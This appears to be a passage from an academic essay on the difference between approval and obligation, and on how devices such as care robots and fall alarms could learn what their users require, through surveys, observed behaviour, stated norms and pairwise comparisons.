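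Linguists call "must" and "have to" strong necessity and "ought" and "should" weak necessity. On von Fintel and Iatridou's account, "must" means that the act happens in all the favoured options, while "ought" means that it happens in the best of them by some further standard. Nora's promise, for example, rules out the options in which she goes home. Judged by Walter's taste in music, the best of the remaining options might be those in which she plays Schubert. In that case, she must play, and she ought to play Schubert.

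The account needs a way to tell which considerations bear on "must" and which bear only on "ought". Rubinstein's (2013) examples in *Figuring out what we ought to do* suggest that what both speakers take for granted matters more than what the speaker cares about more, and she rejects the idea that "must" goes with the latter. Two trains go to Vladivostok, and the Chinese one is much more comfortable than the Russian one. To someone who only wants to get there, "you have to take the Chinese train" sounds false. But if the traveller and her friend have just agreed that she can't stand discomfort, the friend can say it naturally.

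According to Hohaus, Weingartz and Boomars (2024), Rubinstein holds that the additional considerations behind "ought" are open to negotiation. Her *On Necessity and Comparison* connects "ought" with "better" and allows for a strong necessity that doesn't involve comparison.

When Walter tells Nora "you ought to play tonight", he offers his wish for music as one consideration, which she can weigh against how tired she is. When he says "you have to play tonight, you promised", he relies on a promise that neither of them disputes. A stronger wish for music would not justify the second remark.

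The word "must" isn't a reliable sign of a demand. In an example from Hohaus and colleagues, the A-line is the only train to Harlem, so a passenger who wants to go there by train must take it. But nobody is entitled to make her go. Kaufmann notes that "She has to be here!" can simply express what the speaker wants. *Weak and Strong Necessity Modals* quotes a passage in which Gibbard considers whether "must" might suit his purposes better than "ought", but worries that it suggests too much urgency when the considerations on each side nearly balance.

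McNamara built the distinction into a logic that starts with a set of acceptable options and then ranks them. Suppose Nora has promised half an hour of music and has four options for the evening: playing for an hour and taking requests, playing for half an hour and taking requests, playing for half an hour without taking requests, and going home. Only going home is unacceptable.

- She *must* play for at least half an hour, because she does so in every acceptable option.
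- She *ought* to play for an hour and take requests, because that is the best acceptable option.
- *The least she can do* is play for half an hour without taking requests, because that is the worst acceptable option.

As with the borrower's options, the ranking leaves open which evenings are acceptable, and here the promise determines that. Darwall credits McNamara with suggesting "must" for what morality requires and "ought" for what moral reasons favour.

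### A user's wishes and a user's instructions

Suppose Walter also has a speaker in his room. Because he owns it, he may tell it what to do. He gives it an instruction if he says, "Play the piano station every evening at eight", but he only tells it what he likes if he rates evening piano music at 1 in a survey.

How much he likes something doesn't determine whether he has ordered it. He may love the piano station without having asked for it tonight. He may hate listening to the news and still order it for seven every morning because he thinks he should keep up with the world. So the speaker has to play the news, which he would rate at −0.5, but doesn't have to play the piano, which he rates at 1.

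Walter's liking for piano music may fade without his noticing, but an instruction to play it normally stands until he withdraws it or it expires. If his enthusiasm drops from 1 to 0.6 over the winter, the speaker should still play at eight, because he hasn't told it to stop.

An owner's approval is not yet an order, because having the authority to give orders isn't the same as using it. The manager of the home may approve of Nora's playing and be entitled to put it on her schedule, but until he does, she can go home. In the same way, Maria has the authority to make her health tracker send the evening summary. She could do so in one sentence, and her rating of −0.9 for a missing summary makes it very likely that she would, but she has not yet done it.

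Saying that a smart speaker "must" do something is odd, since nobody can sensibly blame it. On Darwall's account, we can address a demand only to someone who can act on it because she sees that it is legitimate. A smart speaker carries out instructions but can't do this. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, therefore pair each artificial agent with a "principal", the person or organisation that answers for what it does. They hold that the more autonomous an agent is, the more accountable its principal becomes.

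An obligation on a device involves two relations. The device has an instruction to carry out, and a person or organisation may have to answer to somebody if it doesn't. The home would presumably have to answer for the care robot in the common room. If the robot stays silent on an evening when the home has promised music, Walter should complain to the manager.

### When everyone in the room approves

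The robot has now taken over from Nora, and all twelve residents rate "play music at eight" at 1. Each of them would be delighted if the robot played music, but none has a claim that it should, because the robot doesn't belong to any of them and the home hasn't promised them music.

Adding up the residents' approval doesn't give them a right to the music either. If they had a right to it simply because they all wanted it, they would have a right to anything else they all wanted, including a bigger television. Mill makes a similar point about generosity. Some moralists say that mankind as a whole has a right to all the good we can do, although no individual does. Mill replies that they are treating generosity as a debt.

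A group can make a demand if it acts as a group. Von Wright observes in the Gifford Lectures that prescriptions among equals more often take the form "We command" than "I command", for example when one member won't join in the work toward a common goal. The residents could hold a meeting, vote for music at eight and pass the decision on to the home. That would be one act by the group, whereas the survey recorded twelve separate opinions. The vote would bind the home only if the home's rules gave the residents a say over the robot; otherwise it would be a request.

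A group's demand also needs an addressee. Von Wright discusses a captain who tells the passengers on his overcrowded boat, "Someone ought to leave the boat." He hasn't ordered any particular passenger to leave. He may only be telling himself to pick someone, or he may be ordering the passengers as a group to make sure that one of them leaves. Similarly, even if the residents all think that somebody ought to provide music on Fridays, that doesn't oblige Nora or the robot to do it.

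Claims held by several people are harder to waive than a claim held by one. If the home has promised all twelve residents music and Walter releases it from its promise to him because he has a headache, the other eleven can still insist on the music. A system that reduces a group's wishes to an average score can't represent this. The average would hardly move if Walter changed his mind, and it wouldn't show whether anyone still had a claim.

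### Can approval grow into an expectation?

This may make the line between approval and obligation look too sharp. Members of a group usually come to expect things of each other without holding a vote. If everyone in the home has approved of the Friday music for years, and everyone knows it, one could say that the residents have come to expect it and that the home now owes it to them.

Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, quote the sociologist Jack Gibbs, who found three elements in the various kinds of norms: groups evaluate behaviour, expect it to happen, and react to it, for example with sanctions. One can easily lead to another. For example, the residents like the robot's music, so the home keeps providing it. After a year they count on it, and they complain when the robot stays silent one Friday. Ajmeri and colleagues also describe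 norms as mutual expectations, and contrast them with values, which motivate people from within.

But "expect" has two meanings. The residents may expect *that* there will be music, as they expect that the lift will be slow. Or they may expect music *of* the home, and think it has let them down if there is none. Years of approval and regular music explain why the residents predict more music, but don't yet show that they are entitled to demand it.

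Mill describes one way a judgement about an action can become a demand. He counts it as unjust to disappoint expectations raised by our own conduct, at least if we raised them knowingly and voluntarily. Suppose the home prints "Music every Friday at eight" in its brochure, and Ilse asks her daughter to visit on Thursdays instead so that she won't miss it. The home has led her to rely on the music, so it can't simply switch the robot off. If Ilse had merely noticed through the door that Nora practises on Fridays, Nora would owe her nothing, however much Ilse had come to enjoy listening.

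So a group's settled approval can help create an obligation, but only together with something the other party has done. The residents' approval was a reason for the home to start the music evenings, and it explains why so many people came to rely on them, but the home's conduct gave the residents a claim.

The difference matters when the home wants to stop the music evenings. If it promised them, it needs the residents to release it, but if it only raised an expectation, fair warning may be enough. It could announce that the evenings will end in a month, giving Ilse time to move her daughter's visits back to Friday. After that month, the home would no longer owe the residents the music, even if they still rated it at 1.

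## How can a system find out what its users require?

A resident who rates "music at eight" at 1 may have no claim to the music, a claim that only she can waive, or a claim that lapses after a month's notice. A system that stores only the rating can't distinguish these cases. To find out which applies, someone has to ask her other questions or look for other evidence.

### Five questions

For an action in a given context, five questions cover most of what the approval rating leaves out. (The questions and the case about falls below are illustrations, not a tested questionnaire.)

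1. Is it acceptable to do it?
2. Is it acceptable not to do it?
3. What would excuse not doing it, such as a cost or a more important goal?
4. Who may demand it, and who may waive it?
5. What should happen if it isn't done?

| Answer | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Doing it is acceptable | a permission |
| Doing it is unacceptable | a prohibition, if the matter is the user's to decide |
| Not doing it is acceptable | no obligation based on this user's wishes |
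| Not doing it is unacceptable | possibly an obligation, depending on who may demand the action |
| Something would excuse not doing it | an exception to the obligation |
| Someone may demand it and has done so, or has a promise of it | an obligation |
| Someone may waive it | an end to the obligation when that person waives it |
| Something must happen if it isn't done | a further obligation that applies only after a violation |

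When people are asked whether it would be acceptable not to do something, their answers depend on what they imagine happening instead. Suppose a resident says it would be unacceptable for a device not to alert the staff when she falls. She may be picturing a night on the floor. If the device called her daughter next door, she might not mind that no carer came. So the question should describe the alternative, as in "Would it be acceptable if you fell and nobody found out until breakfast?" This can also reveal an obligation that leaves a choice, such as telling either the staff or the daughter.

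Another resident might find both answers unacceptable. She doesn't want the staff to see her on the floor, and she doesn't want to lie there alone. If the device recorded both a prohibition on calling the staff and an obligation to call them, it could not comply with both. It is better to ask her whom the device should call.

Asking everything about every action would take far too long. The privacy survey behind the smart speaker norms has 825 questions about acceptability, and asking five questions about each of those cases would make 4,125. But a system can skip some questions, since a user who doesn't mind an omission needn't explain what would excuse it. If a survey collected judgements of omissions, a system could also predict a user's judgements from those of similar people, as Serramia and colleagues do for acts. It couldn't predict who may demand an action in this way. For example,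 it could learn whether the home has promised Ilse anything from her contract, but not from the answers of people like her.

### Two residents who fall

Suppose every room in the home has a sensor that can alert the staff after a fall. The alert sounds an alarm in the corridor, which wakes people at night. Walter and Ilse both rate "alert the staff if I fall" at 0.9, but they answer the other questions differently.

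| | Walter | Ilse |
|---|---|---|
| Is it acceptable if nobody finds out? | yes, he often slips off his chair during his exercises and gets up again | no, she once lay on the floor for three hours |
| What would excuse a missing alert? | almost anything, such as people being asleep | only that a carer is already with her |
| Who may demand or waive the alert? | nobody has promised him one | Ilse, because her contract promises alerts; her daughter may not waive them |
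| What should happen if it fails? | nothing | the device should alert the staff as soon as it can, and the home should explain what went wrong |

Walter approves of alerts and doesn't mind their absence, so for his usual falls an alert is optional:

⟨Walter has fallen, Per(alert)⟩ and ⟨Walter has fallen, Per(¬alert)⟩

Ilse finds a missing alert unacceptable, and her contract entitles her to insist on one. Her answer about excuses supplies an exception, and her right to waive the alert adds another condition:

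⟨Ilse has fallen ∧ no carer is with her ∧ she hasn't waived the alert, Obl(alert)⟩

If the alert fails, a second norm obliges the device to send it as soon as possible. The explanation is the home's job.

So at three in the morning, the device in Walter's room may stay silent to let people sleep, but the one in Ilse's room must sound the alarm.

But Walter was thinking of slipping off his chair when he answered, not of breaking his hip. The designers should ask him again about a context in which he falls and hasn't got up after five minutes. If he says that a missing alert would then be unacceptable, an obligation becomes a serious possibility, but he has no contract like Ilse's and hasn't instructed the device.

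The manager can order every device in the building to sound the alarm when a resident stays down for five minutes. Walter's device is then obliged to do so too, but because of the manager's order. Unless the order allows it, Walter can't waive this obligation by telling his device not to sound the alarm, whereas Ilse can waive alerts that only her contract requires.

### "Wrong", "forbidden" and "should"

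The designers also have to decide how to word the question. They could ask Ilse whether a missing alert would be wrong, unacceptable or forbidden, and her answer might depend on which word they use.

O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, tested how much such words matter. They had 740 people judge 15 short stories online. Some were versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by killing one, and others dealt with acts such as lying or keeping a lost wallet. Each participant rated statements like "turning the train was wrong" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). The researchers randomly assigned each participant one adjective for all 15 stories, and half of the participants saw it with "morally" in front.

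| Adjective | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| wrong | 5.81 |
| inappropriate | 5.80 |
| forbidden | 5.59 |
| blameworthy | 5.45 |

The differences are statistically significant but small. The choice of adjective explained about 2% of the variation in the answers (a generalised eta-squared of 0.019), and adding "morally" explained less than 1%. The order of the stories mattered more in the trolley cases, where it explained about 8%.

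Converted to the scale from −1 to 1, the gap between "wrong" and "blameworthy" is only 0.09. It was larger for some topics, such as disgusting behaviour, which scored 4.10 for "inappropriate" and 3.41 for "forbidden", a gap of 0.17 on the converted scale. But both scores are below the midpoint of 5, so on average people didn't condemn the behaviour with either wording.

O’Hara and colleagues conclude that researchers can legitimately compare studies that use different words. That seems fair for these four words, but they all express disapproval of something a person did, and none concerns whether an action is required. O’Hara and colleagues suggest comparing judgements that use these words with judgements about what people should do or what would be best.

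A 1999 meta-analysis by Holleman found that people are reluctant to "forbid" things that they will readily "not allow", although the two mean the same thing. Asking survey respondents whether to forbid something may therefore produce fewer prohibitions than asking whether to allow it.

Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, did include "should". Their 660 participants judged dilemmas in which someone can commit a smaller wrong to prevent a greater harm. Each participant rated, in random order, whether the act was wrong, blameworthy, impermissible or unacceptable, whether the person should do it, and whether it was the best action. They saw the same dilemma three times, once with no mention of the law, once with the act explicitly legal, and once with the act carrying a four-year prison sentence.

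The "should" and "best action" questions produced harsher answers than all the others, on a scale where higher numbers mean stronger condemnation of the act. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal suggest that people didn't want to look cold by recommending the sacrifice. A simpler explanation is that someone who thinks the act is optional will deny that it is wrong, but also deny that the person should do it. Her second answer looks harsher than her first, even though both express the same opinion.

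They mention an earlier result that fits less well. In a 2015 study by Gold and colleagues, more people thought that the trolley should be diverted than thought that diverting it was permissible. If the same people answered both questions and "should" meant "must", some of them would have been calling an impermissible act obligatory. So "should" is a poor word for finding out what people require, which is unsurprising because people also use it for recommendations.

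The legal status of the act also changed the answers. Condemnation averaged 3.35 out of 7 when the act was legal, 3.90 when the dilemma didn't mention the law, and 4.37 when the act was illegal. The difference between the legal and illegal versions is 0.34 on the scale from −1 to 1, which is more than the 0.25 between a neutral rating and the smart speaker threshold.

The law had the largest effect on "impermissible", with an eta-squared of 0.031, against 0.015 to 0.018 for the other terms. This pattern appeared when the researchers analysed the data by participant but wasn't significant by dilemma, so it needs replication. If it replicates, a resident who is asked "Is the device permitted to stay silent?" may answer partly by guessing the home's rules. "Would it be acceptable to you?" is a better question about her own view, and the designers can look up the rules.

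### Good, but does anyone expect it?

Researchers can also ask separately how good an action is and how much pressure people feel to do it. Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Social Chemistry 101*. They took 104,000 everyday situations from an advice column, a collection of short stories and two Reddit forums, and had crowd workers write 292,000 rules of thumb about them, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am."

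Workers then picked out the action in each rule and labelled it. One label, social judgement, records how good or bad the action is, from −2 to 2. Another, cultural pressure, records how strongly people feel pushed to do or avoid the action, with "discretionary" in the middle. Other labels record whether the action is legal and how many people would probably agree with the judgement.

Forbes and colleagues plotted the pressure people feel to do or avoid an action against their moral judgement of it, multiplied by how widely people share that judgement. Most actions lie roughly along a line from bad ones that people feel pressure to avoid to good ones they feel pressure to do. But some good and bad actions are discretionary, and some morally neutral ones come with strong pressure. Pressure tends to follow the judgement when most people share it, and varies much more when the judgement is controversial.

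The plots don't show how often the labels diverge. In a footnote, Forbes and colleagues warn that they treat ranked categories as numbers for illustration only and aren't making quantitative claims. One subset would be good for measuring the divergence, because 50 people labeled each of its 400 rules. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) reused this subset.

The two labels are more useful than a single approval rating. "Good but discretionary" fits buying a friend dinner, and "neutral but under pressure" fits returning a colleague's greeting. But the pressure label records what workers in one culture, English-speaking North America, think other people feel. People can feel such pressure without having a duty, as with the carers' unpaid Sundays. The legality label doesn't identify every duty either, because Nora's promise to play the piano binds her even though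 no law is involved.

The instructions also excluded some of the most useful evidence. To keep the rules varied, Forbes and colleagues told workers to avoid "trivial inversions", which reverse both the judgement and the action. Someone who had written "It's good to buy your friend dinner" was not supposed to add "It's bad not to buy your friend dinner". This treated the second rule as if it followed from the first.

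### Watching what people do

A device could watch how people behave instead of giving them questionnaires. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built simulated agents that learn norms this way. The setting is a Markov game, a model in which several agents act step by step and each new situation depends on the current one and their actions.

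The agents collect apples, which grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirty. Cleaning the river takes effort and earns the cleaner no apples directly. Norms can be prohibitions, such as not taking apples from someone else's territory, or obligations with a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30% polluted, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

A newcomer watches three experienced agents and considers 68 possible norms. It updates its belief in each one by Bayes' rule:

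P(norm | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | norm) × P(norm)

Observed behaviour makes a norm more credible if that behaviour would be more likely with the norm than without it. An agent that cares only about apples has little reason to walk to the river and clean it. If such agents keep doing so, an obligation to clean is a good explanation.

The experienced agents followed five norms (two prohibitions and three obligations). After 300 steps, the newcomer had learned 83% of them on average, counting a norm as learned when its probability reached 0.95. But only 32% of the norms it had learned were ones the others followed. Watching for longer helped it find more of the real norms and also increased the share of false norms among those it learned. After 75 steps, it had found only 25% of the real norms, but 47% of what it had learned was correct.

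Some of the false norms closely resembled real ones, such as a rule with a pollution limit of 40% instead of 30%. Others were accidental. The cleaners kept the river's pollution from ever exceeding 55%, so nobody had moved around above that level, and the newcomer concluded that doing so was prohibited.

The newcomer also missed a real obligation. Farmers were obliged to pay their cleaners in apples, but they had to run after the cleaners first and often failed to pay in time. After 300 steps, the newcomer's average confidence in this norm was only 0.4. It often took these failures as evidence that the norm didn't exist, when it was just hard to follow. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that many human obligations remain in force even though they are hard to fulfil.

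A more basic problem is that regular behaviour can come from habit, taste or duty. The newcomer recognises duties by comparing what the others do with what they would do if they only wanted apples. In the nursing home, if Nora regularly plays on Fridays because she enjoys it, her playing is no evidence of a duty. But an observer who assumed that she just wanted to go home after work would conclude that she had to play.

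In another experiment, three agents started without any established norms, but each assumed that the group had some. They tried out possible norms and watched one another. Each agent took the others' trials as evidence of a rule, so they eventually agreed on a set of norms, many of which served no purpose.

Reactions to an omission are better evidence of a requirement than the behaviour itself, because Hart's rules differ from habits in that people consider criticism for breaking them justified. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left out such reactions, although they say that sanctions can provide evidence that a norm exists. However, an observer has to wait for someone to break the rule, which takes longer the better people follow it.

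### Listening to what people say

Users can state their norms so that a device does not have to guess them. Olson and colleagues store each statement as obligatory, optional or impermissible, so their agent initially distinguishes "You must share my health conditions with my children" from "You may share them".

When the agent plans, however, it treats both as permissions. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that norms in their system constrain plans the agent has already formed, and that even a "must" creates no intention to act.

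The approach was tested with SocialBot, a chat assistant that remembers people's preferences and shares them with others when permitted. In one test dialogue, Plato says that he likes juice and soda. He forbids SocialBot to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, but then says that it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot should answer that it can't say, because neither of Plato's two norms is a special case of the other, and in such conflicts the prohibition takes precedence.

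SocialBot gave the right answer in all 1,536 dialogues, which the researchers constructed to cover every type of conflict. This is good evidence that it can keep track of what it may reveal, but no evidence that it can handle obligations, because replacing every "may" with "must" would leave its answers unchanged.

The same researchers had already built a logic that does keep the difference, in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024). In this logic, obligations extend to more general actions and prohibitions to more specific ones. For example, if you must wear a helmet on a bike, you must wear head protection, and if you mustn't help cook, you mustn't help cook vegetables. But an obligation to cook doesn't oblige you to cook any particular thing, so someone can say without contradiction that you must cook on Monday and that helping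 to cook that morning is optional.

If Ilse tells her fall alarm, "You must tell someone when I fall," the device has to tell someone, but it doesn't have to tell her daughter. Ilse can add that telling her daughter is optional without contradicting her first instruction.

The wording of a statement doesn't always show whether it is an order or a request. In an example from the 2024 calculus, your sister once told you not to help her cook and now says, "Help me cook these vegetables." Under the calculus, her words make your help obligatory. Perhaps they do, but she may only be asking, and then you can say that you are busy. "Call a nurse if I fall" is ambiguous in the same way. A device could ask, "Do you want me to do this every time, even at night?"

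A statement also doesn't show whether the speaker has any say in the matter. SocialBot avoids this problem by always consulting the norms of the person whose preferences it would reveal, which works for privacy. But if Ilse's daughter tells the device to alert her too whenever Ilse falls, somebody has to decide whether the daughter may give that instruction.

### Asking people to compare

People often find it easier to compare two courses of action than to state a rule. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) uses such comparisons to learn what different groups of users value. The program shows a user two sequences of actions, and the user says which better fits a value such as safety and which they prefer overall. Users can also say that they are indifferent.

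The program produces a score for each action on each value, a division of the users into groups, a set of weights for each group showing how much its members care about each value, and a policy for acting on those weights. None of these outputs is an obligation, a prohibition or a permission.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users. In one test, 15 simulated firefighters gave different weights to following professional practice and to saving lives whatever the consequences. The program's value systems matched about 97% of their overall preferences. The other test had 28 users of a simulated car that balances reaching its destination with safety and comfort, and the value systems matched about 91% of their preferences.

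Even perfect accuracy wouldn't reveal obligations, because of how the program turns scores into preferences. If A and B are the total scores of two sequences, the program estimates the strength of the preference for the first as:

p = exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B))

Adding the same number to A and B leaves p unchanged. Suppose Walter scores an alert after a fall at 5 and no alert at 3, while Ilse scores them at 1 and −1. A score below 0 means "unacceptable". The difference is 2 for both people, so p is about 0.88 for both. The program can learn that Walter and Ilse prefer an alert, and how strongly, but not that Ilse finds having no alert unacceptable.

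Comparisons can help determine what counts as an excuse for not sending an alert. The home could ask Ilse whether she would rather have an alert that wakes the whole corridor or no alert and a quiet night. If she chooses the alert in every such comparison, the device should send it even if it makes a lot of noise. But the comparisons still don't distinguish something she badly wants from something the home owes her.

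The program also adds up the weighted scores for the different values, so in principle enough passenger comfort can make up for some danger to pedestrians, just as enough errands could outweigh the delivery robot's shipment. A designer who thinks the car must never run anyone over has to add that rule separately.

### Which mistake is worse?

Since none of these sources is completely reliable, the home needs a threshold for how much evidence is enough to oblige a device to act. That threshold depends on how harmful mistakes would be.

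If the home wrongly requires Walter's device to report every slip, the alarm wakes people unnecessarily and carers hurry to a man who is already back in his chair. After enough false alarms, they may stop hurrying. If the home fails to recognise that Ilse's device must alert the staff, she may lie on the floor until breakfast after a fall.

Let q be the probability that the action is really obligatory. Let F be the cost of wrongly imposing an obligation and M the cost of missing a real one. Imposing the obligation has an expected cost of (1 − q) × F, and not imposing it has an expected cost of q × M. Imposing it is therefore the better bet when:

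q > F / (F + M)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a missed fall alert is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary one. The home should then oblige the device to send alerts if the chance that they are obligatory is above a threshold of about 2%. For sharing playlists, an unwanted transfer might be five times as bad as a missing one, which raises the threshold to about 83%. If 30% of users who strongly approve of each action also consider it obligatory, these numbers favour an obligation for fall alerts and a permission for playlists, although the approval ratings are the same.

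The home can use such a calculation to choose an action under uncertainty. The calculation doesn't show that Walter has a claim to an alert, so the home should record the obligation as provisional until someone has asked him.

The calculation also needs accurate probabilities, which learning from behaviour doesn't yet provide. The newcomer in the apple game accepted a norm only when it was at least 95% sure. If its probabilities had been accurate, at least 95% of the norms it accepted would have been real, but only about 32% were. One reason is that it judged each norm as if it were the only one in force, so the same behaviour could count as evidence for each of several overlapping norms.

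Asking users what they require is usually less trouble than making either mistake, but the system has to ask in advance, because someone who is unconscious on the floor can't say whether she would want an alert.

A missed obligation, like the difference between Ruth's and Maria's trackers, may stay hidden until something competes with the action, such as a rule of thumb about not waking people at night. A false prohibition can stay hidden too. The newcomer's ban on moving when the river is very dirty does no harm while the river is clean. If pollution ever passed 55%, the ban would keep the agent still just when somebody needed to walk to the river and clean it.

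The two mistakes also differ in how soon people notice them. Walter will complain after the third unnecessary alarm, and the home can change the rule. Ilse won't notice that her device lacks an obligation until it fails to sound the alarm. The home could find out sooner by staging a fall in her room at night, when the device has a reason to stay silent.
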